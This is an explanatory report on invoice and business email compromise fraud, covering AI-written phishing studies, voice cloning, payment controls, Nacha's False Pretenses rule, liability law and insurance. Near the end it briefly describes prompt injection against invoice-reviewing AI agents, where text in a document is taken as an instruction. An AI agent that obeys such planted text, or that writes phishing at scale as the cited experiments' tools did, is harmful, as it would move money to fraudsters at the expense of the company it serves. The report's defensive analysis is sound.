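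In the survey by Francia and colleagues, extra detail did make the emails more persuasive. When GPT-4o was given only a person's workplace, 31.9% of participants said they would open the link. When it was also given their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project, 43.0% said they would. The figure was 47.3% for emails in which a named sender mentioned the real coworker. A fabricated thread also uses colleagues' names, but the effect of the name alone is unknown because every survey email that mentioned a coworker also contained other personal details.

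Ratings of suspicion show a similar pattern. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group judged real phishing emails and another judged AI-written ones based on public social media data. Compared with harmless emails, the first group rated the real phishing 1.61 points more suspicious, while the second rated the AI-written phishing 0.36 points less suspicious.

An email's topic can matter more than whether AI wrote it. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside a large university and found AI about as effective as people. But 40 of 227 AI emails on a timely topic led to a click, compared with 1 of 216 on a common phishing topic. A pilot with 25 people, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), couldn't establish whether GPT-4 or people wrote better text messages. Participants were about twice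 as likely to say they would click on messages about their job as on messages about hobbies.

An invoice sent to accounts payable is already relevant to the clerk's job, and most participants in Raywood-Burke and colleagues' experiment would have answered a plain one. AI may therefore add less to a fake invoice than to a cold email about a conference. Its main contribution may be writing the conversation that appears below the invoice.

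### AI-made documents and cloned voices

The evidence on AI-made documents comes mostly from investigators' accounts. Jonathan Marks, a forensic investigator at the accounting firm BDO, told the Journal of Accountancy that criminals now build complete vendor identities, with fake W-9s and AI-generated websites. Emily Chee of BDO Canada said that expense fraud was rising and that altering a receipt no longer required skill with Photoshop. The article gives no rates for either kind of fraud.

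AI probably helps less with forging an invoice than with faking a photo of a receipt. An invoice is a typed page and a W-9 is a public form, so fraudsters could forge both long before chatbots existed. A photo of a receipt used to be harder to fake, but it is more useful to an employee padding an expense claim than to an outsider billing accounts payable. An AI-generated website could help the outsider more, because a clerk who looked up Tarrowby would find what looked like a real consultancy.

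The FBI's figures give only a loose upper limit on companies' losses to cloned voices. The bureau describes fraudsters who send an email in an executive's name and then call in the executive's cloned voice. Its $30 million figure for AI-related BEC covers AI-written emails as well as these calls, so the calls account for at most $30 million of the losses labeled as AI-related. The FBI separately reports just over $5 million for distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a family member in trouble. The employment fraud labeled as AI-related does target companies, often through faked voices or video in job interviews, but according to PPC Land the usual aim is access to a company's network.

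Knowing an executive's voice can be a useful check, as it was for the lawyer at Gen, but a good clone might have fooled him. A clerk who has never spoken to the chief executive doesn't have that check.

### Campaigns that run without people

The Journal of Accountancy also says AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, are increasingly able to find targets, string victims along and attempt fraud with little human help. The phishing experiments support part of this claim. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built could research people, write to them, send the emails and record who clicked, although human experts wrote its instructions. Czybik and colleagues' system generated 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers checked every email before sending and removed four as inappropriate.

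Neither experiment tested what happens after the click. An invoice fraudster may also have to answer the clerk's questions, and needs a bank account to receive the money and a way to move it before the bank can recall it. A chatbot could plausibly answer the questions. Opening accounts and moving money usually involve identity checks and often other people, so automating the emails removes only some of the work. Trustmi's figures don't separate automated campaigns from manual ones, so they don't show how common such automation is.

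### Cheaper fraud or a new kind of fraud

Clay Kniepmann, a forensic accountant, told the Journal of Accountancy that AI-assisted email fraud is "the same scheme", but more convincing because AI can fill gaps with public information. The history of Ghost Executive supports this view, since Abnormal traced the campaign to June 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT appeared.

AI has made phishing emails cheaper to write. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an AI-personalized email at about $0.03. A person took seven minutes to write one, which would cost $3.50 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. At the click rates in their experiment, each click would cost about $0.30 with AI and $14 by hand. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the audience is large.

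Those savings matter less when each bill is for $48,000. A hundred emails written by a person would cost $350, so a skilled fraudster could profit even if only one in a thousand led to a payment. Sending a forged approval to many companies doesn't require AI. Ordinary mail-merge software could have filled in each company's details in the August campaign that Microsoft described.

AI helps unskilled fraudsters more than skilled ones. Marks says AI has "dramatically" lowered the level of skill required. Someone who writes poor English can now produce a believable exchange between two American executives. This could increase the number of fraudsters without making the best forgeries any better. It also makes language errors, the top warning sign in Trustmi's poll, less useful to employees.

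A large enough fall in cost could still change how the fraud is done. Fraudsters used to choose between sending one story to a million recipients and researching a few carefully. At three cents an email, they can give each company its own thread, with the right names and a plausible project. They would still lack private information. They can easily find the chief executive's name through a web search, but can rarely learn that way who approves a $20,000 plant invoice or whether approvals arrive by email.

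Voice cloning is more likely to count as a new kind of attack. Crimson Kingsnake emailed employees who doubted a bill. A fraudster with a voice clone could phone them instead and sound like a particular executive, which few fraudsters could have done before.

None of this shows that AI caused the rise from 119 attempts to 597. BEC complaints to the FBI didn't rise in 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use, but did in 2025. Better tools may have had a delayed effect, but the FBI has no AI figures for earlier years to test that. Trustmi would need to establish what share of attempts in each of its two periods involved AI. Even a large increase in that share wouldn't prove that AI caused the rise, because fraudsters who switched to AI might otherwise have sent the same invoices from a template. Stronger evidence would be faster growth where AI removes an obstacle, such as in languages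 the gangs previously wrote badly.

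## Which checks stop a forged payment request

Trustmi's main advice, as SecurityInfoWatch reported it, is to verify financial documents and apparent executive approvals independently. The advice is sound, but a check is independent only if the fraudster doesn't control the source of the answer, and several common checks don't meet that condition. The clerk who receives Tarrowby's bill could phone the number on the invoice, read the bank letter and visit the website named in the email, and all three would agree because the fraudster supplied them.

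A simple ratio expresses how much a passed check is worth:

value of a pass = chance that a genuine request passes ÷ chance that a forged request passes

Nearly every real supplier sends a complete W-9, and so does nearly every careful fraudster. The ratio is close to 1, so the form barely changes the odds. Suppose instead that the clerk asks the plant manager, who confirms 95% of genuine purchases and mistakenly confirms 1% of invented ones. The ratio is then 95. (Both percentages are invented.)

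The table shows how seven common controls perform against the two patterns that Trustmi named.

| Control | Ghost Executive | Deadline Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back to a number on file | Exposes the forgery if the clerk reaches the supposed approver | Exposes an invented debt or a changed account, if the deadline doesn't stop the clerk from calling |
| Approval recorded in the payment system | Makes an emailed or scanned approval worthless | Helps unless a real approver gives in to the deadline |
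| Matching to a purchase order | Stops a bill for something nobody ordered | Stops an invented debt, but not a real invoice with a changed account |
| Second approver | Adds little if both people read the same thread | Adds little if both people believe the deadline |
| Account validation | Has no bearing on the approval | Can reveal an account in the wrong name |
| Email authentication | Has no bearing on the quoted conversation | Has no bearing on the debt or the due date |
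| Waiting period for new bank details | Gives the clerk time to ask the executive | Takes away the advantage of a short deadline |

### Calls to a known number

Surfside Beach, South Carolina, tried to verify a payment change in March 2026 and still lost $545,598.30. According to WFAE's *SC beach town loses $500,000 in phishing scam* (2026), the town's public works director exchanged messages with the chief executive of Wildcat Contractors on the morning of March 9 about a check for work on underground power lines. Ninety minutes later, someone posing as Wildcat's project manager asked for an electronic transfer instead.

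The town sent the money on March 13. Earlier that day, according to the email security company Paubox, it had emailed Wildcat's genuine domain to ask for a phone call and received a reply with a phone number. Paubox concludes that the town undid its own check by sending the request through a compromised thread. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because investigators couldn't establish whether Wildcat or the fraudsters wrote the reply. Either way, the number came from an email about the payment, and the town never reached Wildcat's chief executive, whose number it could have taken from its own records.

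The FBI advises companies to verify account changes through a secondary channel, but that wording is too loose because it includes calling a number the fraudster supplied. Wells Fargo gives more precise advice, telling customers to use only contact details they already know and trust. Barclays adds that they should never rely on an incoming call for confirmation.

One company in the survey by AFP (2026) avoided a loss from the same mistake by luck. Its accounts payable staff called the number in a fraudulent email to confirm new bank details, and the person who answered presumably confirmed them. The company's system then failed to record the change correctly, so the money went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, but it was returned because the receiving account couldn't accept wires. The staff spoke to the real client only after that.

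Whom the clerk should call depends on what the fraudster has forged. If Corriden, the real pump supplier, seems to have changed banks, the clerk should call Corriden on the number in its vendor record. Tarrowby is an invented company, so calling it would not help, even on a number the clerk found online. Journal of Accountancy reports that fraudsters can now use AI voice agents to answer a fake vendor's phones. To check Tarrowby's bill, the clerk should call the plant manager and the finance director.

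For a call-back rule to work reliably, an unanswered call has to count as a failed check, however close the deadline is. The company also has to protect the stored phone number as carefully as the account number. Otherwise a fraudster could ask the clerk to update Corriden's phone number one week and its bank account the next, and the clerk would call the fraudster to confirm the second change.

### Approvals, purchase orders and second approvers

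The most direct defense against Ghost Executive is to accept approvals only in the payment system, where a fraudster can't forge one without the approver's login. If everyone at the manufacturer knows that approvals never arrive by email, the rule also makes a forged thread look suspicious. In their survey of AI-generated phishing, Francia and colleagues found that participants often became suspicious when a request came through an unusual channel, even if it looked professional. They suggest that an AI model can insert plausible personal details but lacks information about which channel is normal in a particular workplace.

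But an entry in the system only proves that the approver clicked "approve". Another company in AFP's survey received fake invoices from a scammer who had taken over a key vendor's mailbox, and the invoices went through "all approval steps" as usual because the real approvers were fooled. An overdue notice could also fool a finance director with 80 invoices to approve on a Friday afternoon. An approval is stronger evidence if it comes from someone who knows whether the work was done.

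Matching invoices to purchase orders would stop Tarrowby's bill, except that companies often buy consulting without a purchase order. The manufacturer could close most of this gap by requiring one for every service above a certain amount. But a $5,000 limit would still have let through the smallest invoices, of about $4,850, in the 2025 campaign Mimecast detected.

Matching also doesn't check the bank account. Surfside Beach owed Wildcat a fourth payment on a real project, so comparing the invoice with the contract would have shown nothing wrong.

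A second approver helps only by catching forged requests that the first one misses. Suppose each of two employees overlooks 20% of forgeries. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they read the same thread and are fooled by the same forgeries, 20% still get through. Clay Kniepmann, the forensic accountant, told Journal of Accountancy that two people should be involved in moving money, and the magazine adds that a second review guards against outside fraud. The second review works much better if the two people have different tasks. For example, the clerk could check that someone ordered the work while a colleague phones the supplier about the account.

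### Bank accounts, email domains and waiting periods

The simpler form of account validation confirms that an account exists, which is almost no help because fraudsters need a working account to receive the money. The stronger form compares the account holder's name with the supplier's. It would catch a fraudster who passed off a personal account in someone else's name as Corriden's.

Fraudsters can get around the stronger form too, by opening an account with a real vendor's details so that the check finds a match. *Four Successful Fraud Scams Reported in the Last 90 Days* (2025), from IOFM, a training organization for accounts payable staff, describes this method and cites a New York property firm that allegedly lost $19 million after a fraudster opened an account in the name of the vendor it meant to pay. Barclays also warns that a match in Confirmation of Payee, the British service that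 compares names with account numbers, is not enough.

An invented supplier is harder to catch with account validation. If the fraudster registers a business called Tarrowby Advisory and opens an account for it, validation will correctly show that the account belongs to Tarrowby, even though the payment is fraudulent. The clerk might do better by searching the company's own vendor file. Jonathan Marks of BDO advises companies to look there for suppliers that share a bank account or give only a post office box as an address. This search might reveal a fraudster who has billed the manufacturer before under another name.

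Email authentication helps against someone who fakes Corriden's exact address, but a fraudster who registers a similar domain passes the check because they own that domain, as Paubox explains. In the Surfside Beach case, the fraudsters replaced the "l" in "wildcat" with a capital "I", which looks the same in many fonts. They also registered a domain that resembled the town's, so people on both sides wrote to the fraudsters without realizing it. A clerk can't reliably see such a difference, but software that compares each sender's domain with those in the vendor file could detect it, because the stored domain predates the request.

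A waiting period for new bank details works mainly against Deadline Deception. If the manufacturer always waits at least five working days before paying a new or changed account, the clerk doesn't have to judge whether Tarrowby's deadline is real, and can tell the sender about the rule. Honest suppliers will sometimes have to wait too, which is hard on any that are short of cash.

However, a waiting period helps only if someone uses it to call the supplier or the approver. Surfside Beach paid four days after the fraudulent request, and neither side noticed the fraud for 45 days.

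IOFM also recommends calling the supplier within 48 hours of a large payment to ask whether it arrived. The timing matters because the FBI has a 75% success rate in recovering funds when victims discover such frauds within three days, according to WFAE. Wildcat was expecting its money and would have said that it hadn't arrived. The same call to Tarrowby would be useless, since the fraudster would confirm receipt.

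### Software that looks for unusual payments

Trustmi's software tries to automate part of this work. As Nacha describes it, the software builds a baseline, or record of what is normal, for each vendor from past payments, vendor communications, invoice patterns and the history of bank details. It then scores how far each new payment deviates from that baseline. The software labels every ACH payment SAFE or UNSAFE before it enters the network, according to Nacha's partner listing, and a large deviation triggers an alert or a block.

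Suppose Corriden has invoiced the manufacturer every month for two years, always for between $40,000 and $55,000 and always with the same bank account. Then an invoice for $48,000 arrives. The amount is normal, but the invoice names a new account and comes from an email address the company first saw yesterday. Neither departure from the baseline proves fraud, though together they are unusual enough to justify a call.

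The fraudster didn't write the two years of payment history, which is the best argument for Gabay's view that companies should examine all the elements of a request together. The method therefore works best when someone diverts payments meant for an established supplier. Tarrowby has no payment history, so the software would have to rely on other signs, such as the missing purchase order or an approval that exists only in an email.

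Eftsure, a competitor of Trustmi, criticizes this approach in *A $545,000 spoofing scam shows why payment verification can still fail*. It argues that large companies still lose money because their software examines how a transaction behaves but doesn't independently confirm who owns the account. Eftsure sells that confirmation, so it has a commercial interest in its view, as Trustmi does in its own. Eftsure is right that unusual behavior can't settle whether a request is forged, since a real supplier that changes banks also departs from its usual pattern. But confirming who owns the account can't settle it either when the supplier is invented.

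There is no known independent test of Trustmi's detection. Nacha's two texts and Trustmi's March release include no detection or false-alarm rates. Academic tests exist for a narrower task. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) compares methods for recognizing BEC from emails, not for judging a payment by its history. A fair test would hide realistic forged requests among a company's past payments and have someone other than the seller count the forgeries caught and the false alarms.

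In AFP's survey, 17% of organizations used AI against payment fraud. Most respondents said use was limited because the technology was immature or expensive, or because they relied on existing controls and banks.

### Why most alerts would be false

Most of the payments flagged by even a very good detector will be genuine, because fraud is rare. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 100,000 payments, 10 of them fraudulent. If its software catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine ones, it will flag 9 fraudulent payments and about 500 genuine ones.

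frauds caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.005 ≈ 500

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ 509 ≈ 1.8%

Staff would have to investigate about 57 alerts for every fraud they found. Overall accuracy is nearly useless to a buyer, because the seller could truthfully advertise that the software classifies 99.5% of payments correctly, while a program that approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time.

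The share of alerts that are real falls further when fraud is rarer. Trustmi's published figures suggest roughly five detected attempts per 100,000 payments. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 504 alerts, and fewer than 1% would be real. Reducing false alarms raises that share much more than catching the last few frauds. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.05% of payments in the original example, it would raise 59 alerts, and 15% of them would be real.

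The software can be worth buying even if few of its alerts are real. Checking 509 alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 127 hours, which costs around $3,800 at $30 an hour. Nine frauds the size of Tarrowby's bill would cost $432,000.

The greater danger is that people stop taking alerts seriously. A clerk who has just cleared 50 false alarms may clear the next alert without calling anyone. If staff dismissed half the real alerts this way, the company would stop four or five frauds instead of nine. Eftsure also reports seeing finance leaders argue for overriding warnings because they were sure a fraudulent request was genuine.

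The software would also mark one fraudulent payment as safe. If the company had stopped making call-backs for payments marked SAFE, no check would be left to catch it. The verdict is more useful for deciding which ordinary payments need extra checks than for justifying a skipped call-back when a bank account changes.

### What training achieves

Ray Sang, a finance director at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, told Journal of Accountancy that training is "the best control for any organization". CRMXchange reports that 49% of the 1,000 US workers in Trustmi's poll asked for more fraud training. But the best experiment on training gives less reason for confidence in it.

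*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month experiment in 2023 on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The center randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent them all simulated phishing emails. Four groups saw different kinds of training after clicking on a link, and the fifth saw only an error page.

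Training reduced the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied far more by email, from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The mandatory yearly security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

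One reason is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who received one but didn't finish it. That could be because careful people are more likely to finish, although Ho and colleagues found no such reduction among people who completed a static page.

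Compulsory training might do better. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* studied more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one group. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But the program covered every employee, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Success rates also ranged from zero to 36% across the 31 email templates, so a change in the mix of templates could have produced part of the improvement. About one in ten recipients (10.6%) fell for one of the more successful emails, whose subject line began "RE: Quick approval".

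Simulated attacks can backfire. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on one simulated phishing email and seeing the training page that followed made a university employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Training pages that appealed to emotion, gave a simple rule of thumb, or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect. Pages with an annotated copy of the phishing email slightly increased it.

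None of these studies measured whether employees called a colleague before paying an invoice, so while they are good evidence against relying on staff to recognize forgeries, they are weak evidence about teaching staff a verification procedure. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching staff that correct personal details don't prove a message is genuine, and having them practice verifying requests through known contacts, but they didn't test this advice. A company could test it cheaply by sending its own accounts payable staff a harmless forged invoice with a forged approval and counting how many phone the supposed approver.

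### Who is responsible for stopping the fraud

Trustmi also recommends that finance and security teams share responsibility for payment fraud, with common escalation procedures and risk metrics. It made a similar case in 2025 with a survey of 525 finance and cybersecurity leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Georgia CEO's *One-Third of Organizations Say Finance & Security Disconnect Contributed to Fraud* (2025) reports that only 27% said the two teams shared responsibility for preventing fraud. Most named a single team, but finance and security leaders were almost evenly split over which team should be responsible. About 34% said poor alignment between the two had contributed to a recent fraud or near miss.

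The payment could plausibly go through if the security team and accounts payable each notice something slightly odd but have nobody to tell. The security team can see that Tarrowby's domain is two days old but doesn't know whether the manufacturer hired a consultant, while accounts payable can look for a purchase order but doesn't check domain registrations.

The survey doesn't show that shared responsibility reduces losses, though, because the published results don't compare companies that share it with companies that don't. People also tend to blame poor coordination after a loss, whatever the cause. Trustmi sells software that connects the two teams' systems, which almost exactly matches one of the report's four recommendations, summarized by Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Supercharges Corporate Fraud as Finance and Security Teams Struggle to Unite* as "Deploy cross-platform detection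 systems". The other three are to unify responsibility, invest in defenses that withstand AI-generated attacks, and track the full cost of fraud.

The survey also asked which controls had failed. Respondents named email security most often (44.6%), followed by staff training (32.2%), compromised outside vendors (31.6%) and bank account validation (26.5%). A tool that few companies use can't fail in many incidents, so these figures don't rank the controls by quality. More tellingly, 21.5% said staff had followed the validation steps and the steps hadn't worked. This would happen if a clerk called a number from the fraudster's email.

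Shared escalation could be as simple as having anyone who doubts a payment report it to one named contact, who can hold the payment without permission from the executive whose name appears on it. Removing the need for that permission matters for Ghost Executive, because a junior employee may otherwise hesitate to question what looks like the chief executive's decision.

SecurityInfoWatch's article doesn't specify which metrics the teams should share. They could track the percentage of bank-detail changes that someone confirmed by calling a phone number already on file, which would show whether the company performed the check. They could also track how long it takes to put a payment on hold after an employee first doubts it. Both would be better than counting blocked emails, which is a poor measure because the count rises whenever fraudsters send more.

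### AI agents that review invoices

Companies are starting to hand parts of accounts payable to AI agents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes agents that extract data from invoices, compare it with purchase orders and contracts, look for duplicates, reconcile suppliers' statements and execute payments. The purchasing and vendor tools that Trustmi announced in March are also agents. Trustmi said they would "eliminate manual review processes", according to Financial IT.

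An agent's main advantage over a clerk with hundreds of invoices is that it can check the supplier's domain, search the vendor file for a matching account number and read the contract for every invoice, including at the end of the month. It can then pass the doubtful ones to a person with the evidence attached. For Tarrowby's bill, it could report that there is no purchase order, no earlier correspondence and no approval in the system.

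Those facts are useful because they come from the company's own records. If the agent treats the emailed conversation as an approval, it will make the same mistake as the clerk, and may repeat it across thousands of invoices before anyone notices.

Unlike clerks, agents may also mistake text in a document for an instruction to follow, a problem known as prompt injection. Journal of Accountancy lists it among the risks of using agents to move money. *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (Loregian, 2026) describes a trial by the security company Darktrace, whose email software caught a message containing such an attack before it reached the agent.

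A company can limit the damage by not letting the agent that reads suppliers' emails and invoices change bank details, record approvals or release money. The agent can still recommend that the clerk pay Tarrowby, but the payment system should block the payment until the plant manager and the finance director have logged in and approved the bill themselves.

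## Payment rules and who bears the loss

If the food manufacturer pays Tarrowby's bill, its employees will have released the money with their own logins. US law treats that very differently from a theft with a stolen password, and the manufacturer will probably bear the whole loss. Nacha's 2026 rules require companies and banks to look for such payments but don't change who bears the loss.

### What the False Pretenses rule requires

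Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* defines False Pretenses as inducing a payment by misrepresenting any one of the following:

- the person's own identity
- the person's association with someone else, or authority to act for them
- the ownership of the account that will receive the money

Nacha's explanation adds that the term covers BEC and vendor impersonation, but not "scams involving fake, non-existent or poor-quality goods or services".

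Companies, payment processors and banks must have procedures reasonably intended to identify payments that someone may have obtained this way or without authorization, and must review those procedures at least once a year. The duty took effect in two phases.

| Start date | Companies and processors that send payments | Sending banks | Receiving banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2026 | Those that sent at least 6 million ACH payments in 2023 | All | Those that received at least 10 million in 2023 |
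| June 19, 2026 | All others | Already covered | All others |

June 19 was a federal holiday, so Nacha gave Monday, June 22 as the practical date for the second phase. According to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*, the first phase applied to only about 175 receiving institutions, but they handled around 70% of the payments received. The food manufacturer pays only hundreds of invoices a month, so its duty began with the second phase in June.

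The rule gives companies a lot of freedom. They don't have to screen every payment or check any payment before processing it, although Nacha acknowledges that checking beforehand gives the best chance of preventing fraud. They can exempt payments they consider very low risk, but they can't decide that they need no monitoring at all. Nacha's example of a suitable procedure for companies is a control on changes to vendors' payment details. The manufacturer could probably comply with a written call-back procedure and a yearly review, without buying any software. Nacha's 2023 proposal called for a "detection system", but the final rule replaced that phrase with "processes and procedures".

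Companies will mostly encounter the rule through their banks, which have to make sure that customers comply. According to guidance distributed by PaymentsFirst, a payments association, a bank can audit a company's compliance and suspend its ACH agreement for a breach, and emailing account details without encryption violates Nacha's rules. A bank letter attached to an ordinary email, like the one the manufacturer's clerk accepted from Corriden, would therefore be a problem even if the supplier were genuine.

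A receiving bank can look for signs of fraud that the sender can't see, such as a large business payment into a new or personal account, and can delay access to the money while it investigates. Since October 2024, it has also been able to formally return a payment that appears to result from false pretenses (Atlanta Fed, *Nacha Rule Changes to Fight Authorized Payment Scams*, 2024).

All of this applies only to ACH. If Tarrowby asks for a wire transfer instead, Nacha's rule doesn't apply.

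### Three cases under the definition

The easiest case is a fraudster who poses as Corriden and asks the manufacturer to pay its next pump invoice into a new account. The fraudster lies about their identity and about who owns the account, and either lie alone would be enough.

In the second case, the fraudster again writes as Corriden, but adds a fake conversation in which the finance director approves the invoice. The false vendor identity already makes the payment meet the definition. The forged approval probably does too, because the fraudster wrote part of the conversation as the finance director. Clear Lake Bank's customer guidance, *ACH Origination Rules & Updates*, lists posing as a vendor and posing as a chief executive or finance chief as separate examples of false pretenses.

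For the third, harder case, suppose the fraudster registers Tarrowby Advisory as a company, opens an account in its name and bills the manufacturer $48,000 for an energy review that nobody carried out. Tarrowby gives its true name, doesn't claim to represent anyone else and owns the account. The fraudster lies only about the work, and Nacha excludes scams over non-existent services.

The better reading is that Tarrowby's bill falls outside the definition, though there is an argument for including it. The exclusion appears in Nacha's explanation, not in the definition itself, and it is a better fit for a buyer whose order never arrives than for a company that never ordered anything. But the definition still requires a lie about identity, authority or account ownership. Posing as a real consultancy could count as a lie about identity, but then so would posing as a real shop to sell non-existent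 goods, and the exclusion would have almost no effect.

Tarrowby's email would fit Nacha's definition of False Pretenses if it included a forged approval from the finance director, because the fraudster would then have posed as the director. Adding only a false overdue notice would not be enough. Most Ghost Executive attempts should therefore count as False Pretenses, whereas a Deadline Deception attempt counts only if the fraudster also lies about identity, authority or the account. The manufacturer loses $48,000 either way, so limiting its own checks to payments that fit the definition would be a mistake.

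### Trustmi's claim about the rule

In its May release announcing its partnership with Nacha, Trustmi quoted Gabay as saying there was now "a mandate that matches the threat". The claim is about right for vendor impersonation and forged approvals. The duty to watch for this kind of fraud was new, since Nacha had previously required companies to screen only certain online debits and small test payments.

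Nacha's rule doesn't cover wire transfers, and it probably doesn't cover a real company's bill for work it never did. Gabay also said that companies now "have to validate intent", but the rule doesn't mention intent. In its release, Trustmi says it helps customers meet the requirements in ways that include continuous monitoring and validation of payments before they enter the ACH network. Both may be good precautions, but validating payments at that stage goes beyond what Nacha requires.

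Both organizations have an interest in the partnership. Trustmi can use the compliance deadline to sell its product, and Nacha (2026) directs companies that haven't complied to a resource center with a list of vendors, including its Preferred Partners. Jane Larimer, Nacha's chief executive, welcomed Trustmi in the release but didn't repeat Gabay's claim or vouch for the product.

The 597 fraud attempts in Trustmi's data can't show whether the rule works, because most companies had been subject to it for only about a week when the half-year ended.

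### Why the paying company usually bears the loss

Nacha expressly left liability to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on bank transfers that US states have adopted. New York's version (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2026) treats a payment order as the customer's own if the customer authorized it. The manufacturer's employees authorized the payment to Tarrowby, although they did so because of a lie.

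The manufacturer would therefore have little chance of recovering the money from its own bank. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Complaint Dismissed Where Hacker Induced Wire Transactions Authorized by Bank's Customer* (2022) describes a court ruling that, because the customer had authorized the wire, the bank wasn't liable for failing to detect the fraud and the quality of its security procedures didn't matter.

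The receiving bank is also hard to sue, as Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator in New York state, found out. According to the opinions by Judges Niemeyer and Wynn (2025) in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, Studco received an email in October 2018 in the name of Olympic Steel, its supplier for more than nine years, with new bank details. The email came from a ".net" address instead of Olympic's ".com", and the new account was at a local credit union in Virginia, although Olympic was based in Ohio. Studco didn't verify the change. It sent four ACH payments totaling $558,868.71, and later paid Olympic again.

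The account belonged to a customer of the credit union, 1st Advantage. She had answered a fake job advertisement and believed she was handling money for a real estate business. The credit union's software flagged that her name didn't match Olympic's, but it produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, many for differences as small as a missing initial, and nobody read them.

A trial court ordered 1st Advantage to repay Studco because reasonable procedures would have revealed the mismatch between the account name and number. The Fourth Circuit appeals court reversed the order in March 2025. Under Article 4A, a receiving bank can rely on the account number and ignore the name unless it actually knows that they refer to different people. A warning that no employee has read doesn't count as knowledge. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*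 (2025) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case that October, so the ruling stands.

Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. He pointed out that 1st Advantage had begun investigating the account before Studco's last two payments, worth more than $150,000, and that an employee could have seen the mismatch then. But in his view, Studco couldn't sue the credit union directly. It had to claim from its own bank, JPMorgan Chase, which could then claim from the credit union.

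The official comments on the law, reproduced in the D.C. Council's *Misdescription of beneficiary*, defend placing the loss on the payer because the payer dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong account number. This argument is reasonable when a phone call to the supplier would have prevented the loss. It is less convincing when the receiving bank's computer already has evidence that the name and account number don't match, because the rule gives the bank little reason to check that evidence.

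The law gives the payer one protection. When the name and account number don't match, the payer's own bank bears the loss unless it can prove that the payer knew a receiving bank might go by the number alone. One signed statement is enough proof for all later payments, so a company that signed one when it opened its account has lost this protection, perhaps without noticing. The protection wouldn't help against the registered Tarrowby, because its name and account number match.

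Nacha's rule could still indirectly shift some losses to receiving banks. PaymentsFirst's guidance lists a name mismatch among the warning signs for these banks. If an employee reads such a warning before a payment arrives, the bank has actual knowledge of the mismatch and can no longer safely rely on the account number. Since banks don't have to check before they credit the account, the rule is more likely to shift the loss on later payments in a series like Studco's than on the first.

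### What insurance covers

A standard crime policy may cover none of the loss. National Law Review's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* (2026) explains that cover for employee theft doesn't apply because the employee who made the payment stole nothing. Many courts have refused claims for computer fraud when an employee chose to make the transfer. Cover for fraudulent instructions to a bank can also fail, because the instructions came from someone authorized to give them.

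Insurers sell an add-on, called a social engineering endorsement, to fill this gap, but its limit is often only $25,000 to $250,000. In December 2023, Perry & Perry Builders, a Texas policyholder, sent $874,863.70 to someone posing as a steel vendor, in two payments less than a minute apart. According to National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026), the company's insurers paid $250,000, and the court rejected the company's argument that the payments counted as separate claims. Nearly $625,000 of the loss was uninsured.

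Some endorsements also require the company to have verified the request. *Call Me Maybe* (2023), an article by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, criticizes insurers for charging premiums for this cover while making it depend on independent verification, in some policies through a different channel from the original request. Intact Insurance (2026), which sells such policies, says a policy may require evidence of specific verification steps. A clerk who skips verification to meet a false deadline may therefore lose the company both the payment and its insurance cover.

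An insurance policy's definitions can matter as much as its limits. *Mississippi Federal Court Finds Social Engineering Endorsement Required Pre-Existing Business Relationship* (Campbell, 2026) describes a Mississippi law firm that took on a new client in 2024. The client claimed to represent a machinery company and wanted help collecting a debt. The firm received a check for the supposed debt, wired $158,425 to the client, and then learned that the check had bounced. Its insurer refused to pay, and a federal court upheld the refusal. The policy covered impostors posing as someone the firm already did business with, but the impostor was the firm's only client in the matter. Campbell, a lawyer, disagrees with the court's reading but notes that companies can buy endorsements without this restriction.

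Under that wording, a payment to someone posing as Corriden could qualify, but a payment to Tarrowby, a new supplier, probably wouldn't, though a forged approval might change that. PropertyCasualty360's *Court* (2026), a trade report on the case, shows that the endorsement also covered emailed instructions that seemed to come from the firm's own employees. At BlitzMetrics, the instruction to pay came in the chief executive's name, so it might have qualified. In the coaching case, an insurer could argue that the instruction came from the invented coach, not from the executive quoted below it.

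### Rules in the EU and the UK

Studco's bank in the US didn't have to compare Olympic's name with the name on the account. In the EU, a payer's bank has to compare the names for certain transfers and warn the payer of a mismatch before the payment. This duty began in October 2025, according to Binar's summary of the EU reforms. A similar check would probably have shown Studco that the account wasn't Olympic's.

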